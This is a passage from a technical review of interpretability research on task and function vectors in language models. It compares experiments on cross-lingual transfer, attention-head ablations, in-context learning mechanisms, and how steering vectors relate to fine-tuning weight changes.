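Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, tested whether a vector from sentences in one language works in another. The model labeled each sentence with any emotions it expressed, such as anger, fear or joy. To build the vector, they chose attention heads using an unrelated task, picking out a word from a list, then averaged those heads' outputs on emotion prompts with five examples each. Spreading the injection over several layers worked better than using one or two.

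The table gives macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and false labels, weights each emotion equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Language of the sentences | No vector | English vector | Vector from the same language | Five examples in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 66.6 |
| German | 16.9 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 54.1 |
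| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

The English vector worked about as well as a vector from the target language, though both usually did much worse than examples. Vectors from different languages were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94–0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85–0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. In this experiment, the vectors seem portable and nearly invariant.

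Transfer was less even in Llama. On Russian sentences, the English vector raised the score from 21.9 to 42.4, and the Russian vector to 53.3. But the Russian vector also worked best on English, German and Spanish sentences, so it may be a better vector overall.

The French function vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance* encoded the language as well as the task. The result from Xue and colleagues probably differs because they kept the instructions and emotion labels in English even when the sentence was in German, so the form of the answer stayed the same. The shared wording may also explain much of the similarity between their vectors. Comparing them with vectors for a different task in the same format would show how much of the similarity comes from the wording.

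Xue and colleagues also removed the instruction and added lists of colours and countries as distractions. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 on English and 0.0 on Chinese, and gave answers such as "yellow". The English vector raised these scores to 48.6 and 41.4. The vector directs the model to the list of emotions, and this may be most of its effect, since the model can already recognise emotions.

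Adding the vector to prompts that already had five examples raised the score in 21 of the 25 language combinations and lowered it slightly in the other four. The largest gain was 13.9 points, on German sentences with English examples.

### Relations in pictures

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* tests two models that process images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The model receives a picture and the name of one object, and must name a related object, such as the one above it. In OpenFlamingo, vectors from artificial scenes worked about as well on real photographs as vectors from the photographs themselves.

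However, accuracy in the artificial scenes was very low. For objects that had not appeared during extraction, accuracy with the vector was 11% in OpenFlamingo and 23.3% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 9.4% and 21.3% with a four-example prompt. Each scene contained five objects besides the one in the question, so naming one of them at random would be correct 20% of the time. OpenFlamingo's result therefore isn't good evidence that its vectors convey the relation.

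Training the vectors on 1,000 more images, with the models' weights frozen, raised accuracy to 72.2% in Qwen3-VL but to only 13.6% in OpenFlamingo. Weighted sums of the vectors for above, below, left and right also helped with diagonal relations such as "above left". Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% with these sums and 28.7% with four examples.

OpenFlamingo's vectors for opposite relations pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.94 between "above" and "below", compared with 0.01 in Qwen3-VL. A high cosine can therefore be as misleading as a low one. For example, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, even though their second entries, which might encode the relation, have opposite signs. The similarity between emotion vectors from different languages could be misleading in the same way.

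These experiments show some transfer from one kind of picture to another. None of them moved a vector between text and images, so they don't show that reading about a relation and seeing it produce the same vector.

### Negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether vectors can convey tasks that depend on the structure of a sentence. They had GPT-J and Qwen3-4B find the negation word in sentences from reviews and, as a separate task, find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, the scope is "call customer service often".

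They posed the scope task in four output formats. These are the accuracies with ten examples and no vector:

| Output format for the scope | GPT-J (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out the words | 56.9 | 76.0 |
| Put brackets around them in the sentence | 22.6 | 69.8 |
| Give only the last word | 24.5 | 32.6 |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models' ability to do the task therefore depends heavily on the format, even with examples in the prompt.

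Yanaka and Yamamoto then left out the last format and tested vectors on the queries that each model had answered correctly when given examples. The vectors recovered about 90% of these answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B when the task was to find the negation word, but only between 0% and 50% when the task was to find its scope. Residual-stream task vectors worked better than function vectors on the scope task, possibly because replacing a hidden state removes earlier results that adding a vector leaves in place.

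The success with negation words is only modest evidence that the vectors capture negation, because all the sentences used "not", "no" or "n't", and a simple baseline scored 64.7%, slightly above both models with ten examples. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the failures on scope may occur because the models struggle with multi-token answers or with the idea of scope itself. Answer length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word.

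Yanaka and Yamamoto didn't compare the scope vectors from different output formats or apply a vector from one format to another. Their results show that a working scope vector is hard to extract, but they don't show whether the formats would share one.

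## Do activation task vectors explain in-context learning?

Activation task vectors explain part of in-context learning, mainly for short and familiar tasks. Injecting a vector can make a model do a task, and disabling the attention heads that supply function vectors greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. There is much less evidence that injecting a vector recreates what happens inside the model when it processes examples.

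People can easily confuse three claims:

- **Sufficiency.** Inserting the vector makes the model do the task.
- **Necessity.** The model can't do the task from an ordinary few-shot prompt if someone removes the vector or the components that produce it.
- **Naturalness.** Inserting the vector puts the model in the state that examples would have put it in.

None of these claims implies the others. For example, inserting a task vector can make a model perform a task, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses such a vector when it learns from examples in a prompt.

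### Overriding the examples in a prompt

The extraction experiments suggest that a task vector is sufficient for many simple tasks, with exceptions such as the two-way mappings that Dong and colleagues tested. But most of these experiments left the examples out of the prompt. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the later layers can also attend to the examples.

Hendel and colleagues therefore set the vector against the examples. They gave the model examples of one task and patched in a task vector for a different task that accepts the same queries:

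| Task in the examples | Task of the vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no vector (%) | Accuracy on the vector's task, after patching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92 | 77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95 | 78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96 | 95 |

The model mostly followed the vector, which Hendel and colleagues take as support for their two-stage account. If the later layers instead worked directly from the examples, for instance by finding the one most similar to the query, the model should have performed the task in the prompt.

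The result for lists is weak evidence, though. In the extraction experiments, the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights picked the first letter of a list 77% of the time when given neither examples nor a vector. Patching might have produced the 78% just by erasing the instruction to give the last item. The verb result is more convincing, because a model is unlikely to write "going" after "go →" unless something in its input or activations points to that form. Hendel and colleagues report only how often the model did the vector's task, so we can't tell whether its other answers followed the examples.

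### Removing the heads that supply the vector

Researchers test whether a model needs a component by disabling it and measuring how much worse the model performs, a method called ablation. The most important ablations for task vectors compare FV heads with induction heads, which were proposed earlier as the mechanism of in-context learning.

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" stores the fact that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to positions where the stored token matches the current one. This leads it to "Lovelace", and it raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token.

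Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads drive in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models reduced this difference, but removing most other heads increased it. The increase can occur without the model getting better at learning, because a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context. If it loses the general knowledge, the context accounts for more of its success.

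In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score a head for induction, they ran the model on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. The score is the share of the head's attention, at each repeated token, that goes to the token right after that token's first occurrence. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' causal score on 26 tasks.

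They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest scores, and measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 other tasks. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over the tasks, which removes whatever distinguishes one task from another.

Function vector (FV) heads and induction heads are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both FV score and induction score, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, FV heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for FV score. Removing the best induction heads can therefore also remove heads that supply function vectors.

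When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing FV heads reduced it the most. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of FV heads, accuracy in models with more than 1 billion weights fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

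On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two papers therefore disagree largely because "in-context learning" means using a long text to predict its next token in one and learning a task from examples in the other.

These experiments are good evidence that few-shot learning depends on FV heads, but disabling the heads removes more than the vector. It may also disrupt other things the heads do, at the last token or elsewhere.

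#### How FV heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

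Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that a head learns first and later replaces. Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall only because they divide their attention among more patterns. The ablations support replacement, because FV heads with low induction scores matter a lot on their own. But replacement doesn't explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would show whether FV heads need them to develop.

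Few-shot accuracy begins to rise when induction heads appear, long before FV heads appear. The earliest few-shot learning in these models must therefore rely on something other than mature FV heads, probably induction.

### Heads that lower the probability of the right answer

Some of the heads that respond to a task make the model worse at it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers with labels that followed a hidden rule, such as "A if the numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B". One family of rules compared numbers, as in this example, and another depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

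Wang first looked for heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the examples' labels. Wang then assigned each head a role by comparing prompts with the same query but different rules, and measuring how the head's direct contribution shifted the answer. "Writers" shift it toward the correct label, and "cancellers" toward the wrong one. Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of model and rule family, with some heads counted under both rule families.

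Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations. These are three of them:

| Model and rules | All heads (%) | Without writers (%) | Without cancellers (%) | Without either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparisons | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B, comparisons | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Pythia-1B, divisibility | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |

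In Pythia-410M, removing the writer heads lowered the log-probability of the correct label, relative to the wrong one, by 0.25 on the comparison rules. Removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Someone who had only removed both groups together would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

If the same opposing heads are active in the tasks that function vectors represent, the vectors leave out part of what the model does with its examples. Todd and colleagues' method sums the outputs of only the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer, so it excludes heads that lower it.

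Cancellers can be useful, because a head's role depends on the task. When Wang removed the comparison-rule cancellers from Pythia-410M, the model's score for correct antonyms fell by 1.56, so this group helps with antonyms. Wang also cites earlier work on heads that improve a model's overall predictions by suppressing words it predicts too strongly.

The accuracy gains should be read with caution because the models could barely do these tasks, with unedited accuracy between 54.6% and 60.8% when there were two possible labels. On the divisibility rules, always answering "not divisible" would be right about 71% of the time if all the rules and pairs of numbers are equally likely. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages, instead of zero, even raised accuracy on these rules in all three models. Wang also chose the heads by a different method than Todd and colleagues did, and did not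 measure how much the two selections overlap.

### Does injection recreate the model's own state?

An edit that makes a model give the right answer hasn't necessarily changed the state the model normally computes with. A stricter test is to change a stored value and check whether the next step of the computation uses the new value correctly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first applied this test to a task with a known next step.

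They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activations at one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

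A function vector for the first version had a similar effect on the answer to the successful edit, producing the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, but it changed the activations quite differently. Its median cosine similarity with the successful edit was only 0.254, and most of it lay outside the directions that store the state.

#### Comparing the vector with real activations

Translation and grammar tasks have no known next step to check, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test. They paired prompts that had the same query and the same words in the examples, but shuffled the answers in one prompt. They then changed the hidden state at the shuffled prompt's last token in different ways. If a function vector recreates the model's own state, copying the real state from the correct prompt should also work, and so should a vector of realistic size.

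Let $\Delta_i(c)$ be how much change $c$ raises the log-probability of the right answer on prompt $i$, relative to a wrong answer from the same list. Let $G_i$ be the rise when they copy the real hidden states from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. The score for $c$ is

$$E(c) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i(c)}{\text{mean of } G_i}$$

A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means as much effect as copying the states at all those layers. The table gives results for 64 prompts per model:

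| Change to the hidden state | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled down to a natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Real state from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural difference between the prompts, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
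| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In the last four rows, every added vector is as long as the full-strength function vector, which was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Neither the real state nor a vector of natural size had much effect.

The choice of layer may explain much of this. Shih and colleagues intervened at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supply the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. In an ordinary run, the model hasn't computed those heads' outputs by the earlier layer, so the real state there can't contain them. Hendel and colleagues patched at the intermediate layer that worked best, where one real state was often sufficient. Adding a function vector this early does put the model in an unnatural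 state, but a vector added at another layer might be closer to what examples produce.

The models also differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a substantial effect. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well as the right task's vector, though the scores are too uncertain to show a real difference. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it compares two answers from the same list, such as the past tenses of two different verbs. A vector could raise the score by making the answer depend more on the query word, without conveying that the task is to use the past tense.

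These results cover one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues picked because the vector worked well there. The results show that a vector can work without recreating the model's own state, but not how often this happens.

#### Changing the labels

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector carries a general signal for "the correct answer". They assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels while keeping the task the same. Let $g_0$ be the vector's effect on the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ its effect on the same preference when label 1 is correct. They split the effect into

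$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ measures the part that follows the correct answer, and $T$ measures the part that stays with the same label. A general signal for the correct answer would raise $g_0$ and lower $g_1$, so $S$ would be positive. But $S$ was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. $T$ was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without edits, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%.

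The vector's effect therefore didn't follow the new labels, but a vector can represent a task without being a general signal for the correct answer. An instruction like "write the past tense" gives no reason to prefer one arbitrary label over another. Function vectors also depend on the answer format, so a vector from prompts answered with words may not suit one answered with labels.

Shih and colleagues also tested adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it again later. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a separate representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases with a clear effect, the task-specific part of the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late, at layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. The model seems to need the added vector itself to remain in the residual stream for most of the computation.

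### Other explanations of in-context learning

Even if a model uses a task vector, researchers still have to explain how it gets from the examples to the vector and from the vector to an answer. The main alternatives make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the model does with the examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Induction heads find a similar earlier passage and copy what followed it | Removing induction heads greatly reduces few-shot accuracy |
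| Implicit gradient descent | Attention has the effect of a training step on the examples | Fine-tuning on the same examples gives the same outputs |
| Task recognition | The examples identify a task that the model learned in pre-training | Known tasks need few examples, and new rules are hard to learn |

Strict copying can't explain the antonym prompt, because the answer "small" doesn't appear among the examples. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are also evidence against copying as the main mechanism in larger models.

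#### Implicit gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, describe in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning. Suppose one step of gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is the input from example $i$ and $e_i$ is the correction that its error calls for. For a new input $q$, the layer's output is

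$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) q = W_0 q + \sum_i (x_i \cdot q)\, e_i$$

The last sum has the same form as attention without the softmax. It adds up values $e_i$, each weighted by how well its key $x_i$ matches the query $q$. Attention to the examples can therefore change an output as if the weights had changed. Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning and found that the two behave similarly in several respects.

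Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, reply that it isn't enough to show that a transformer could work this way. Much of the theory uses hand-set weights, or models trained only on the kind of task they are tested on. One construction requires key and query matrices with over 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, but LLaMA's are far less sparse. Another of its matrices contains the learning rate divided by the number of examples, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt.

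Shen and colleagues also point out that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not full-batch gradient descent, which averages the errors over all the examples. They confirmed this difference in LLaMA-7B by putting eight news-classification examples in ten different orders.

This rules out exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against a looser resemblance, because a language model reads from left to right and could make almost any procedure depend on order. But in further comparisons on LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues found that in-context examples and gradient descent change the model's output probabilities differently. They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

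Gradient descent and task vectors may be compatible explanations of in-context learning. Hendel and colleagues note that theories of implicit gradient descent assume a known set of parameters for the model to adjust. A task vector could supply those parameters, and gradient descent could be one way to compute it.

#### Recognising the task

"Task recognition" can mean identifying a whole task from pre-training, or only working out which answers are possible. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) uses the narrower meaning. In sentiment classification, task recognition then means knowing that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and task learning means working out which label fits the review.

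They score each attention head for both. Every label $y$ has a vector $u_y$ that the model uses to compute the label's score from the final hidden state. Let $a$ be a head's output, $P$ the projection onto the subspace that the label vectors span, and $y^*$ the correct label. The scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\underset{y' \neq y^*}{\text{mean}}\ a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

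Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and "positive" is correct. A head with output $(3, 3, 1)$ has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head with output $(1, -1, 4)$ has a recognition score of 1.4, and its learning score is also 1.4, the highest possible here.

In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, on average over seven classification datasets. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a valid label, but often the wrong one. The recognition heads' effect on valid labels follows partly from how they were selected, since the recognition score is highest for heads that write most strongly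 in the direction of the labels.

When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters in the example texts, removing the learning heads had little effect, since there was no longer a relation to learn. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect, which suggests that these heads depend on the particular label words.

Removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing recognition heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But Yang and colleagues didn't exclude induction heads that also score highly on another measure, and when Yin and Steinhardt didn't exclude them either, they also found that removing induction heads had a clear effect. The tasks also differ. In classification, the possible labels appear among the examples, so copying can help directly, while a prompt for antonyms rarely contains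 the right answer.

Yang and colleagues used both kinds of head to build task vectors. When the model classified text without examples in the prompt, vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to few-shot levels, while vectors from learning heads improved it less. A classification vector may therefore work mainly by supplying the list of possible answers. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, vectors from learning heads worked better.

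#### Different mechanisms in the same architecture

A model can use more than one of these mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten states. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain is a task, and the model predicts the next state in a sequence.

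When the training data contained many different chains, the model formed an induction head. It looked up earlier occurrences of the current state and predicted from the states that had followed them. This works for chains the model has never seen. With few chains, the model memorised their probabilities and used the sequence to recognise which chain it came from. It encoded each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, averaged these vectors, and decoded the result:

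$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $\lambda$ encodes a pair, $\psi$ is the decoder and $\hat{\pi}_n$ holds the predicted probabilities. The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues patched the vector from one chain into a sequence from another, the model used the first chain's probabilities. Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task experiment had the same outcome, but Gibson and colleagues could trace the circuit that produced it.

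Recognition predicts well from shorter sequences than induction does, but it fails on unfamiliar chains. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned recognition. Models trained on more chains formed induction heads first, then switched to recognition if training continued and there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains. The boundary at 94 depends on which circuit forms faster. Slowing the training of the induction circuit roughly doubled the boundary, and giving the model each chain's identity raised it about tenfold.

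However, a task vector doesn't always indicate recognition. Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified network that could form task vectors but not induction heads. With enough different chains and at least about 100 dimensions, one for each pair of states, its task vectors supported near-optimal predictions on new chains. So finding a task vector in a language model doesn't show whether it has recognised a familiar task or worked out a new one.

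The switch from induction heads to task vectors resembles the order that Yin and Steinhardt observed in Pythia, where FV heads appeared after induction heads. But the processes may differ. The small models switched because they had memorised their training chains, and their predictions on new chains got worse, while Pythia's few-shot accuracy kept improving.

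## How are weight task vectors and activation task vectors related?

A weight task vector changes a model's activations by an amount that depends on the input, while an activation task vector usually makes the same change for every input. If the weight change is small, researchers can compute its average effect on the activations and use it as a steering vector. In a 2026 test on three models, these vectors came fairly close to matching the weight change in one model but did about half as well or worse in the other two. Conversely, a small weight change can exactly reproduce what a prompt does to one query, but each query needs a different change.

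### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, a fixed vector that training has set. If someone changes the matrix by $D$, the output becomes

$$(W + D)x + b = (Wx + b) + Dx$$

The output shifts by $Dx$, which depends on $x$. Adding a vector $c$ to the output instead shifts it by $c$ for every input.

Suppose $D$ has rank one, so that $D = uv^\top$. Then $Dx = (v \cdot x)\,u$. The shift always lies along $u$, and the input determines only its size and sign. With $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (1, -1)$,

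$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and three inputs give these shifts:

| Input $x$ | $v \cdot x$ | Shift from the weight change | Shift from the best fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | 2 | $(2, 4)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| $(2, 1)$ | 1 | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ |

The fixed vector with the smallest squared error is the average shift, $D\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. It matches the effect of the weight change exactly for the middle input, but it produces only half the correct shift for the top input and adds a shift for the bottom one, where the weight change has no effect. The error on any input is $D(x - \bar{x})$, so a fixed vector is a good substitute when the inputs hardly differ along the directions that affect $Dx$.

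This also explains why weight task vectors can have weight disentanglement without anyone choosing which inputs they affect. A vector for traffic signs can have little effect on photographs of dogs if $v \cdot x$ is near zero for those photographs. A fixed activation vector doesn't depend on the input, so the experimenter has to choose which prompts and positions to add it to.

### A constant vector as a change of bias

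Adding a constant vector $c$ to the output of a linear layer, $Wx + b$, gives $Wx + (b + c)$, so injecting the same vector at every position is exactly equivalent to changing the bias. Adding $c$ to the layer's input instead gives $W(x + c) + b = Wx + (b + Wc)$, which is also a change of bias.

In a transformer, adding $c$ to the residual stream after a layer has the same effect as adding $c$ to the output bias of that layer's MLP. Llama and Gemma models have no such biases, so someone would have to add one, with one parameter per dimension of the stream.

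Most of the activation task vectors in earlier sections don't correspond to a change of bias, because a bias acts on every token and experimenters insert these vectors only at the last one. Replacing a hidden state is even less like an ordinary weight edit, since replacing it at every position would erase the prompt.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, extend this algebra to steering that depends on the activation. If a linear layer's output $x = Wh + b$ is steered to $Mx + c$, new weights can do the same job:

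$$M(Wh + b) + c = (MW)h + (Mb + c)$$

A fixed vector is the case where $M$ is the identity matrix. Zhu and Khalili find $M$ and $c$ by training a quadratic function that scores how strongly an activation expresses a concept such as truthfulness, then moving the activation along the function's gradient. They prove that moving along the gradient of a smooth score gives a rule of the form $Mx + c$ only if the score is a polynomial of degree two or less, so steering rules based on more complicated scores have to run alongside the model. On truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, their input-dependent rule matched or outperformed a fixed vector.

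### From a weight change to an average activation shift

In a whole network, a weight task vector changes many layers at once, and their effects pass through non-linear steps. For a small weight change $\tau$, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes by approximately

$$h_\ell(x;\ \theta + \tau) - h_\ell(x;\ \theta) \approx J_\ell(x)\,\tau$$

where $J_\ell(x)$ holds the derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights. This is the tangent-space approximation from earlier, applied to a hidden state instead of the final output. The right-hand side still depends on the input, so the last step is to average it over a set of prompts:

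$$v_\ell = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\ J_\ell(x)\,\tau$$

The result has the same dimensions as the residual stream, so it can be added to the base model's activations. The formula is linear in $\tau$, so the activation vector for a sum of weight task vectors is the sum of their individual activation vectors.

The formula leaves out differences between inputs and the network's curvature, such as the interactions between weights described earlier. Averaging over inputs can cause a large error even when the weight change is small. Suppose an activation equals $w_1 w_2 x$ and both weights rise from 1 to 1.1. For inputs of 1 and 3, the formula gives an average change of 0.4, but the true changes are 0.21 and 0.63.

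*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) proves an upper bound on each error. The bounds depend on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the effect of the weight change varies as that change grows or as the input moves. If these derivatives are small, a fixed vector should work well.

### One gradient step

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested the formula on the smallest kind of weight task vector, a single gradient step. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B and a set of true and false statements, they computed the average activation shift the step caused. They compared this shift with an ordinary steering vector, the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements.

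The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose through the middle layers and peaked at about 0.58 in layers 19 and 20. Random vectors of that dimension typically have a cosine of around 0.03, so 0.58 is far above chance. But it also means each vector's projection onto the other accounts for only about a third of its squared length. Adding the gradient vector to the unedited model raised accuracy on new statements by up to 10 points, much as the ordinary steering vector did.

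The match appeared at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ but collapsed at $10^{-3}$, where the step was too large for the network to behave linearly.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also made random weight changes, kept those that improved a task, and averaged the activation shifts they caused. They used this average as a steering vector on 14 combinations of model and task. They report that it beat a random vector of the same length on 9 of the 14, although in their detailed results it did so on all 14, sometimes by less than a point. On one task, it raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B by 1.2 points but lowered it by an average of 17 points on other tasks.

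The gains in accuracy are weak evidence that these vectors reproduce the weight changes. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the best weight change added 4.7 points, the vector derived from such changes added 10.7, and a random vector added 5.7. Because the derived vector raised accuracy more than the best weight change did, its effect must be partly different. On yes/no questions, for example, simply making the model answer "yes" more or less often may raise accuracy.

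A result for one gradient step may not extend to ordinary fine-tuning. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made small GPT-2 models forget a task and then retrained them with low-rank adapters. The main gradient directions at the start of retraining contained only about 15% of the change that retraining made, while the directions of its first ten steps contained about 77%. The useful directions therefore shift during training, and the derivatives at the starting point describe only the start of training.

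### Complete fine-tuning runs

Kunda and colleagues applied the formula to weight changes from longer training. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters for 100 steps to give a model one of three styles: explaining everything through an elaborate analogy, writing only in bullet points, or using pompous, archaic language. They then computed a steering vector for each style from its adapter.

The table compares adding the adapters to the weights with adding the derived vectors to the activations in all layers. Each number is the share of responses in which a classifier detected the style, averaged over tests that targeted that style, alone or with others.

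| Model | Style | Weight change (%) | Derived vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Analogies | 82.8 | 69.8 |
| | Bullet points | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| | Archaic language | 87.0 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Analogies | 77.5 | 0.3 |
| | Bullet points | 91.2 | 64.1 |
| | Archaic language | 61.3 | 33.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Analogies | 62.3 | 0.3 |
| | Bullet points | 93.2 | 55.9 |
| | Archaic language | 50.0 | 45.0 |

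In Qwen, the vectors reproduced most of the effect, averaging 76.4% compared with 89.4% for the weight change. In Mistral and Gemma, they produced almost no analogies, and their scores for bullet points overstate their effect because these models probably write many lists anyway. Another steering method in the same study scored 31–34% on bullet points in these models, even though it barely produced the other two styles.

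Fixed vectors can produce the analogy style, as one set did in Qwen, so the failure on analogies isn't a limit of fixed vectors in general. In Mistral, adding vectors at a single layer produced analogies in 17.1% of responses, far more than adding them at every layer. This may be because each vector represents a change to the activations of an unedited model, but when every layer is steered, later layers receive activations that earlier vectors have already changed.

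Kunda and colleagues tried to reduce the error by adding small corrections to the merged weights to lower the second derivatives. The corrections raised the average for the derived vectors from 76.4% to 81.2% in Qwen, from 32.6% to 35.4% in Mistral and from 33.7% to 34.3% in Gemma. These increases fit the theory, but most of the gap in Mistral and Gemma remained. Either the corrections left much of the curvature in place, or something else causes most of the gap.

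How widely the change is spread across layers may also matter. The vectors' squared length was spread over the equivalent of about 7 layers in Qwen, 11 in Mistral and 20 in Gemma. The method worked best in Qwen, where the change was most concentrated, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Activation changes trained to match fine-tuning

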